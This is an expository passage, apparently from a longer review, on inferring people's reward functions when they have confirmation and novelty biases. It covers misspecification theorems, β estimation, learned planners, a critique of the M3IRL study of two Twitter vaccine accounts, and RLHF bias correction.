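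Confirmation bias sometimes passes the test of best actions. The learners in Lefebvre and colleagues' simulations overestimated how much better the better option was, so they took it even more often. The coffee drinker's bias fails the test, because she still preferred the coffee machine when it worked only 30% of the time. The novelty bias of the man at the new café also fails, because his bonus of 0.3 outweighed a real difference of 0.1. Even a bonus of 0.01 would reverse any difference smaller than 0.01, so no novelty bonus passes for every possible reward function. A bonus would pass if the observer knew that the options always differed by more than that bonus.

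That test doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong reward function from a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two reward functions. They remove differences that can't affect any ranking of policies, such as a constant added to every reward, and rescale what is left to a standard size. The distance is 0 if both reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are exactly opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

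With this measure, they show that the noisy-rational model keeps the inferred reward function within a given distance of the truth exactly when the person behaves like a noisily rational person whose reward function differs only slightly from her own. Both biases can act like a change in the reward function. Someone with a novelty bonus behaves as if newness were part of her reward. The coffee drinker's habit is like that of a woman with correct beliefs who values coffee at 1.5 times its real worth and tea at half. But these changes aren't slight, because she acts as though coffee were the better drink unless tea is worth more than three times as much to her.

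### Nearly right about patience or probability

In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that an observer with a nearly correct discount factor is not guaranteed to infer a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what they had expected a year earlier. For practically any model with ordinary discounting, an error of any size in the discount factor or the transition probabilities means that the observer can't rule out a distance of 0.5 or more between the inferred and true reward functions.

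Suppose the café offers a subscription that brings a benefit today and a bill tomorrow, and the woman doesn't care whether she has it. Her discount factor is 0.9, so a benefit worth 0.9 would balance a bill of 1. An observer who believes her discount factor is 0.89 might infer a benefit of 0.89 and a bill of 1, which is a trivial mistake. But her choices don't limit how large the two amounts can be, so on his assumption a benefit of 890 and a bill of 1,000 would explain her indifference equally well. At her real discount factor, that subscription would leave her 10 worse off, far more than any drink is worth to her.

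Wrong probabilities cause the same trouble. Suppose the café makes a good coffee 80% of the time, but the observer thinks it is 79%, and her orders show that coffee is worth 2 to her on average. He could infer that a good cup is worth −40 and a bad one 160, which average 2 at 79%. At the true 80% they average 0, so he would advise her to drink tea, which is worth 1.

No sensible observer would believe that a bad cup is worth 160, and Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid such results. The true reward function must be among those still allowed. Such limits matter a great deal for confirmation bias, which amounts to an error about probabilities. The observer who ignored the coffee drinker's error was wrong by only 1 because he knew that getting nothing was worth 0 to her. If he had also had to infer that value, he could have been wrong by any amount.

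### Why the two sets of results disagree

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits best, whereas the subscription example depends on many reward functions fitting. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' assumption is usually false, and that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and may not hold in typical cases.

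They also measure mistakes differently. The observer inferred that the new café was worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, a squared error of only 0.09. But he had put the two cafés in the wrong order, so the distance on Skalse and Abate's scale was 1, the largest possible. If he had instead valued the old café at 6 and the new one at 5, ten times their real worth, the squared error would have been about 49 and the distance 0. The scale based on rankings is the better guide for a friend deciding where to book a table, but someone weighing the table against a taxi fare whose worth is already known also needs the cafés' values to be accurate.

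The last difference is that Hong and colleagues average the model error over the states the person visits, using her actual reward function, while Skalse and Abate require the guarantee to hold in the worst case. It must hold for every reward function under consideration, so a single bad case breaks it. This requirement is so strict that, by one of their theorems, no continuous model of behaviour, including noisy rationality, can guarantee a small distance after a small change in observed behaviour. Part of the reason is that a woman who values coffee at 0.01 more than tea orders almost identically at these machines to one who values it at 0.01 less, though they rank the drinks in opposite orders. Confusing the two would reduce the value either woman gets by only 0.005 a morning.

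If an observer can put reasonable limits on what things are worth, Hong and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to the effect of a small error in the model. Skalse and Abate's results show how much the observer relies on those limits, which he can't learn from the behaviour itself.

### Allowing for more noise

An observer who gives up on modelling a person's biases could treat her as less reliable. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate β for each person instead of setting it to a standard value. They ask the person to pursue four reward functions that the observer already knows, and collect five responses for each. They then use the estimated β to interpret five responses about a reward function the observer doesn't know. When simulated people chose very noisily, this worked much better than assuming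 that β was 1, and nearly as well as knowing the true value. Ghosal and colleagues report that estimating β also helps when people have systematic biases that the model leaves out, both in simulation and with real participants.

They advise anyone unsure of β to guess low. Suppose someone picks an option worth 1 unit less to her than the alternative. A noisy-rational model with her true values gives that choice a probability of 27% when β is 1 and 0.7% when β is 5. A single mistake therefore counts about 40 times as heavily against her true values at the higher β.

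This protects an observer who has seen only a few choices, but it wouldn't help after a thousand mornings with the coffee drinker. The observer who took β to be 5 inferred that coffee was worth 1 more to her than tea. If he lowered β to 1, he would infer a difference of 5. A lower β makes each order weaker evidence, but her orders are all skewed in the same direction, so he would eventually become confident in an estimate that is even further off.

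### Learning the planner from data

If any formula for the bias is likely to be wrong, perhaps a program can learn the bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that learns the whole planner. Since behaviour alone can't identify the planner, they assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and also that either the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks or the person is close to optimal.

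Their planner is a value iteration network. Value iteration, a standard way to compute long-run values, starts with a guess for each square of a maze and repeatedly updates it from the values of the neighbouring squares. The network does ten rounds of these updates, but with adjustable weights in place of the known rules of movement, so it can learn to plan badly in the way a particular person does. To make the network reproduce the person's behaviour, the researchers can adjust either the weights or the rewards while holding the other fixed.

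When some rewards were known, they trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with the rewards attached, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. When they instead assumed that the demonstrator was near-optimal, they first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted its weights and the rewards together on 8,000 demonstrations whose rewards were unknown.

The demonstrators were simulated walkers in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One walker was optimal. Two discounted the future inconsistently, one of them naive and the other sophisticated. One saw only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.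 Averaged over each group of six walkers, the scores were:

| Method | Walkers without noise | Noisy walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner with no bias | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that using a network lost more reward than learning the bias gained. This is clear for the walkers without noise. Learning their planners did almost no better than assuming they were optimal, while an exact planner that ignored their biases did nine points better than any network. Even for the optimal walker, whose planner the network only had to copy, the network recovered about 87% of the reward and the exact planner 98%. One likely reason is that ten rounds of updates can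 spread information about a prize only about ten squares.

The conclusion is reversed for the noisy walkers, where the exact planner scored 48% and both learned planners did far better. On average across all twelve walkers, learning the planner beat every fixed assumption the researchers tried. The rest of the trade-off may also have changed since 2019, because it depends on how well networks can plan.

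Without the near-optimal start, the version that adjusted weights and rewards together recovered only 3% of the available reward. Yet that version was the best at predicting what walkers would do when the walls moved and the rewards stayed where they were. It predicted 72% of the optimal walker's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner, which inferred that walker's rewards best of all, predicted only 26%. Walkers often had several equally good moves, which lowers all these figures. An observer who chose between these methods by their predictions would have chosen the one that learned almost nothing about what the walker wanted, which is the problem Steinhardt and Evans had warned of.

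The same caution applies to any network trained only to predict people's choices, such as the one trained to imitate the ten Lunar Lander players. It can reproduce people's mistakes without distinguishing those mistakes from their aims, unless researchers also supply known rewards, as Schwarzer and colleagues did.

None of Shah and colleagues' walkers had confirmation bias or novelty bias, and their network could not have represented either one fully because it produced a policy from only a maze and a set of rewards. The coffee drinker's behaviour also depends on which cups she has had before, and the behaviour of the man at the counter depends on which drinks he has already tried. A network that learned their planners would also need their histories, and probably many more demonstrations.

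### Limiting the error without describing it

A more recent approach, presented by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, uses no model of the bias. It sets a limit on how much reward each demonstrator could be losing through her mistakes, and keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within her limit. Adding demonstrators can only narrow this set or leave it unchanged. If the limits are correct, the set always contains the true reward function.

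In one test, simulated walkers crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden portals, and each walker knew about only one. Kim and colleagues measured how much the truly best route would lose under the inferred reward function, so that 0 is a perfect score. The loss fell from 0.39 with one walker to 0.04 with 20. A standard method based on noisy rationality stayed at about 0.55, because it gave high rewards to whatever the walkers did most often. In another test, they trained a small language model on demonstrators who each knew how to use only one of five arithmetic tools. The resulting scores were higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the standard method.

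This approach suits the coffee drinker when both machines work half the time. Suppose the observer assumes that her choices lose her at most 0.02 a morning. If she orders coffee on 92% of mornings, coffee could be worth up to 0.5 more to her than tea, or up to 0.04 less. After her months of tea, the range is the same with the drinks swapped. Both periods fit only if the values differ by at most 0.04, so the observer, even without knowing her learning rates, can conclude that she values the drinks about equally.

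The observer needs some basis for setting the limit. If she keeps using the coffee machine when it works only 30% of the time, her mistake loses her about 0.17 a morning. If the observer still allows a loss of only 0.02, he will rule out the truth and conclude that a cup of coffee is worth at least 1.59 times as much to her as a cup of tea. Kim and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows the right limits, researchers should start with generous ones and tighten them while checking how well the results hold up. With a real person, her behaviour may be the only thing to check the results against.

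The method also needs demonstrators whose mistakes differ. Confirmation bias can produce them, because early luck pushes some people towards coffee and others towards tea. Novelty bias tends to push everyone the same way. The man who goes to the new café 73% of the time loses 0.073 a visit on average. From this, and from knowing that the old café is worth 0.6 to him, the observer can conclude only that the new one is worth between 0.5 and 0.87. Observing a hundred other customers with the same tastes and the same bonus would not narrow that range.

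## An attempt with both biases: inferring the aims of two Twitter accounts

In *Cost Function Learning in Memorized Social Networks with Cognitive Behavioral Asymmetry*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2022; journal version February 2024) included both confirmation bias and novelty bias in an IRL method. They call it M3IRL, for memorized model and maximum-entropy based IRL. They modelled how opinions spread through a social network whose members have both biases, and used the model to infer the aims of two Twitter accounts that posted about COVID-19 vaccines. They wanted to help people who fight misinformation, because existing strategies assume that each side already knows what the other wants.

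### How opinions spread in the model

Every person in the model has an opinion between −1 and 1. At each step, her new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions she sees and a fixed innate opinion, which Mao and colleagues left out when they fitted the model to data. An opinion gets more weight the closer it is to her own remembered opinion, which represents confirmation bias. It also gets more weight the further it is from the average she remembers from the people and sources around her, which represents novelty bias. With the functions that the study chose for its data, the weight of opinion x is proportional to

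|tanh(m) − tanh(x)|^(−a) + |tanh(s) − tanh(x)|^a

Here m is her remembered opinion, s is the remembered average of her surroundings, and a is a positive number that sets the strength of both biases. The function tanh compresses the ends of the scale, so a change from 0.7 to 0.8 counts for less than a change from 0 to 0.1. Older observations count for less, with an observation v steps old weighted in proportion to log(v^(−d) + 1), where a larger d means faster forgetting.

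Mao and colleagues illustrate the model with three people discussing the claim that COVID-19 is a hoax. An opinion of 1 means complete opposition to the claim, and −1 means complete support. George's remembered opinion is 0.15, Alex's opinion is 0.8 and Bob's is −0.5. Alex and Bob are both 0.65 away from George, but Alex also opposes the claim, so the researchers expect George to favour him. The tanh function produces this asymmetry by shrinking the distance to Alex to 0.52 and the distance to Bob to 0.61.

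Suppose George listens only to these two and a is 1. With confirmation bias alone, he gives Alex 54% of the weight and moves to 0.21. Now suppose he also has novelty bias and remembers an average of 0.5 from his surroundings. Bob's view is now much more unusual than Alex's, so George gives Bob 54% of the weight and moves to 0.09.

The older Hegselmann–Krause model represents confirmation bias with a cut-off. Each person averages the opinions within a fixed distance of her own and ignores the rest. If the cut-off is 0.4 and George is at 0.2, he ignores opinions of 0.7 and −0.3, and gives opinions of 0.45 and −0.05 equal weight. If an opinion moves from 0.59 to 0.61, its weight drops from full to zero. A version with separate cut-offs for the two directions can treat Alex and Bob differently, but only if one of them is within the cut-off for his direction and the other is not. Neither version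 includes novelty bias.

Mao and colleagues' weights change smoothly and can differ for opinions at the same distance. This makes their model more flexible, but they assume that people behave like George and don't test it in an experiment.

### From posts to aims

The two accounts' posts are the actions in M3IRL, and each post is a number on the same scale from −1 to 1. Mao and colleagues assume that each account's cost function, r, is a weighted sum of four basis functions, which are fixed ingredients chosen in advance:

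- the followers' squared distance from full support, Σ(1 − x)²
- their squared distance from full opposition, Σ(1 + x)²
- their squared distance from neutrality, Σx²
- the squared changes in the account's own posts, Σ(u_t − u_{t−1})²

Here x is a follower's opinion and u_t is the account's post at time t. The inference finds the coefficients, whose absolute values must add up to 1 for each account. The method then combines the two cost functions into one, giving each account an importance between 0 and 1.

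To connect costs with posts, the researchers use the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions that give the basis functions certain average values, they take the one that assumes the least about everything else. The result is the noisy-rational formula applied to a whole sequence of posts:

p(posts) = exp(r(posts)) / ∫ exp(r(other posts))

The integral covers every sequence that the accounts could have posted, which makes it hard to compute. Mao and colleagues therefore approximate r near the actual posts, using its slope h and its curvature H. With u for the list of actual posts, the logarithm of the probability becomes

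uᵀh − ½uᵀHu + Σ log[w / (e^w − e^(−w))]

where the sum runs over the entries w of the list h − Hu. The approximation is local, so it mostly tests whether the accounts could have done better by posting something slightly different. An earlier method of this kind let actions take any value, whereas this one respects the limits of −1 and 1. It also drops one of the curvature terms inside the integral, which is safe only if the curvature is small.

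The followers' biases enter through h and H. To calculate these terms, the observer has to know how the followers would have responded to a slightly different post. For example, an account that wants its followers to oppose vaccines completely may do better with a mildly critical post than with a furious one, if the followers disregard anything far from their own views. An observer who overlooked the followers' confirmation bias might conclude that the account had only mild aims.

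The method needs only one short sequence of posts. Mao and colleagues regard this as an advantage because an account's aims may change with events, and recent posts may then be more informative than a long history. But a short sequence also contains little evidence.

### Nine accounts and eighteen fortnights

The researchers collected tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from nine users between January and September 2021, sampled every two weeks. Seven users were followers, and the other two, numbered 8 and 9, were information sources. A language model trained to recognise sentiment scored each tweet from −1 (opposition to the vaccines) to 1 (support).

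Sentiment is a poor measure of opinion on vaccines, since an angry tweet can defend them. In one of the study's own examples, the writer supports some vaccines but wants seven to ten years of testing and doubts that mRNA technology can be good for the body. Yet the tweet scored 0.22, which counts as mild support for the COVID-19 vaccine.

Mao and colleagues then fitted the opinion model to 18 observations of the seven followers. The strength of the biases, a, ranged from 0.2 to 2.2. Each follower has a single value of a for both biases, so a follower with a strong confirmation bias must also have a strong novelty bias. The fitted value of d was 6.01, which means that an observation two steps old counts about 2% as much as one that is one step old, so the followers in effect remember only the most recent observation.

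The fitted novelty bias is also hard to recognise as a response to novelty. In the theory, each follower's remembered surroundings change with what she sees, but the fit holds them at −1 for all seven followers throughout. For the three followers whose a is 2.2, a fully supportive post gets 4.6 times as much novelty weight as a neutral one, even if they have seen only supportive posts for months. A constant liking for supportive posts would have the same effect.

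To infer the two sources' aims, the researchers used the last three observations, from mid-August to the end of September, and then repeated the analysis with four. They reported these coefficients:

| | Source 8, three observations | Source 8, four | Source 9, three | Source 9, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from support | −0.0852 | −0.0806 | 0.7815 | 0.7843 |
| Distance from opposition | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
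| Distance from neutrality | −0.1799 | −0.1853 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes in own posts | 0.735 | 0.7340 | −0.2185 | −0.2156 |
| Importance | 0.2040 | 0.2086 | 0.7960 | 0.7914 |

Mao and colleagues concluded that source 8 wanted the public to oppose the vaccine and source 9 wanted the public to support it. They also concluded that both liked to post outlying opinions and that source 9 had more influence. They interpreted the differences between the two analyses as a sign that the method can follow changing aims. But no coefficient changed by more than 0.006, and the two analyses share most of their data, so the results don't show that the aims changed or that the estimates are reliable.

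### Whose biases the method corrects

M3IRL infers the aims of the sources, which it treats as noisily rational and unbiased. The biases it models are those of the followers, who are part of the sources' environment and play the role that transition probabilities play in ordinary IRL. Similarly, an observer could use the coffee drinker's biases to predict how she would respond to the café owner's menu board, and so infer what he was trying to sell. That could be useful, but the observer wouldn't learn whether she really likes coffee. The study therefore doesn't test whether a model of someone's biases helps to recover what that person wants.

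It also can't show that including the followers' biases improved the inference about the sources. Nobody knows the sources' true cost functions, and Mao and colleagues didn't compare their results with those of a model without the biases. They support their conclusions with the accounts' posts, but those posts were the input to the method. Anyone who read an account's tweets against vaccines could guess that its aim was to make people oppose vaccines.

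*Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) inferred the rewards of Twitter accounts, including those of Russian trolls active around the 2016 American election, and had a more independent check, which was to use the rewards to detect trolls. Success would show that the inferred rewards contain useful information, but not that they are what the trolls wanted, since a wrong description of someone's aims can still distinguish him from other people.

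### Errors in the printed formulas

The preprint's formulas and conclusions contradict each other in several places. The least serious contradiction concerns the novelty weight. In the theory, this weight rises with distance from the surroundings, but the formula given for the fit has a negative exponent, which makes it fall. The negative sign is probably a misprint, because the preprint's weights add up to 1, as they must, only if the exponent is positive. The novelty weight also rises with distance in *Social System Inference from Noisy Observations* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the model. The formula at the start of this discussion of the opinion model, with exponent a, follows the theory.

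A second problem affects the conclusion about source 8. In the list of coefficients, 0.735 is the coefficient for changes in the source's own posts, and the coefficient for distance from opposition is zero. But when Mao and colleagues write out the cost function, they attach 0.735 to distance from opposition, and this is their main reason for thinking that source 8 wanted people to oppose the vaccine. Reordering the basis functions wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the fourth coefficient goes with distance from opposition in source 8's cost function but with changes in posts in source 9's.

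The sign of r raises a larger doubt. The probability formula contains exp(r), so posts with a higher r are more likely, and r works as a reward. But the researchers interpret r as a cost that the sources try to keep low. Source 9's largest coefficient, 0.78, multiplies the followers' distance from full support. Source 9 therefore wants its followers to support the vaccine if r is a cost, but wants to move them away from supporting the vaccine if r is a reward, as the formula implies. The conclusions about source 8 and outlying posts reverse in the same way.

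Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't rule out such reversals. But here the observer has already assumed a planner, which should determine the sign, so either the formula or the interpretation must be wrong.

### What four numbers can determine

Correcting these errors would still leave too little evidence to identify each source's aims. With three observations, the method fits seven free coefficients (six for the aims and one for the sources' relative importance) to four numbers, two posts from each source.

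The coefficients also affect the likelihood only through sums over the two sources. For distance from support, the relevant quantity is

0.2040 × (−0.0852) + 0.7960 × 0.7815 = 0.60

Swapping the aims and importance of sources 8 and 9 would leave every such sum unchanged, so the likelihood can't show which source supports the vaccine or which has more influence. This is because the method treats the two sources as a team that chooses all the posts together, although the researchers conclude that the sources had opposite aims.

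The preprint gives the likelihood in numbers, so readers can check how strongly the posts favour the reported coefficients. Those coefficients make the four posts only about 1.16 times as likely as they would be if both sources had posted numbers at random. If both sources had identical aims, with coefficients of 0.67 for distance from support and −0.33 for changes in posts, the posts would be 1.36 times as likely as random ones. The printed likelihood therefore slightly favours two sources that agree over the two opponents that Mao and colleagues describe. Both ratios are so close to 1 that the posts provide almost no evidence either way.

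### What a proper test needs

A proper test of the proposal needs demonstrators who are themselves biased. Researchers must know what the demonstrators want, measure their biases with separate data, and compare the rewards inferred with and without each bias in the model. An easy way to start would be to simulate sources with fixed aims, let them post to followers with known biases, and check whether M3IRL recovers the aims more accurately when it includes those biases. Researchers could then give the sources the biases too.

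Later studies supply parts of such a test. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had known right answers and compared training with and without a correction. They worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a program infers a reward function from people's choices between two responses and uses it to train a language model. Their correction gives each choice its own β:

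β = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(θ − D)])

A second language model estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a bias. The threshold θ and the steepness k determine how sharply β falls as D rises.

Suppose three people choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the inferred reward of the biased answer is higher by 1.1. Now suppose k = 10, θ = 0.5, and the second model gives D = 0.9 for the three biased choices and D = 0.1 for the correct one. β is then 0.02 for each biased choice and 0.98 for the correct one, and the inferred reward of the correct answer is higher by 3.6. The order is now right, although the size of the difference means little.

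Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy, and usually made biased choices three times as common as correct ones. Language models trained with the correction preferred biased answers less often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. This is good evidence that the correction can work when someone can recognise a biased answer by reading it. But the researchers generated the biased choices themselves, and their questions had right answers. In a matter of taste, such as a woman's order for coffee, no judge could tell from the order whether she was biased.

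Another way to deal with false beliefs is to ask questions whose answers they can't affect. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates people who choose between two short stretches of a robot's behaviour. They judge each stretch by its total reward plus the reward they expect afterwards. Two of the simulated people want the robot to reach the same goal, but only one of them believes that the robot can move through walls. The reward can be recovered from their choices despite such errors, and it can be recovered faster if both stretches end in the same place, because a person's beliefs about what happens next then count equally for both.

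An observer may have to intervene to measure the biases. Biechy and colleagues prove that actions alone can't reveal a bias that stays the same whatever the person believes. If a woman mistakes half of all empty cups for full ones, and her machine works half the time, she behaves exactly like an unbiased woman whose machine works 75% of the time. They leave open whether watching is enough to reveal confirmation bias, but prove that a planned series of failures can expose it if the person is confident enough beforehand. A biased learner explains the failures away and keeps choosing an option that an unbiased learner would give up on.

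Their proof compares a biased learner with an unbiased one who has no habits. That may not be enough, because habit can also make an unbiased learner persist. Suppose the coffee drinker and her neighbour both press the coffee button for ten mornings and get nothing, and nobody can see what the tea machine does. The next morning, the coffee drinker has a 51% probability of choosing coffee. Her neighbour, who has no confirmation bias, has a 57% probability, because her habit outweighs what she has learned. Without the habit, her probability would be 10%. A test that looked only for persistence would classify both women as biased, so the measurements must also account for perseveration.

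An experiment with people could combine the symbols Palminteri and colleagues used with new pictures like those in Wittmann and colleagues' study. In the first part, participants would choose between machines that pay coloured tokens of known value, and the researchers would estimate each person's biases. In the second part, the tokens would have new colours, and only the participants would know what they were worth. An observer who saw the choices and outcomes would infer these values using four models, one with neither bias, one with each bias alone, and one with both. The models with one bias would show whether a partial correction does harm in practice. Each model would be scored by the money participants earned if the observer then used its inferred values to choose for them among machines with different odds.

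Tokens have a price, but most of what people want does not, so researchers would need another way to learn whether someone prefers coffee or tea. They could offer the coffee drinker a full cup of each. Her false beliefs about the machines would not affect her choice, since neither cup could turn out empty. This would work less well for the man who orders from the board, because a new drink is still new when it is in front of him. The researchers could let him drink it every day until it was as familiar as his flat white, but that would remove the newness he may have wanted.
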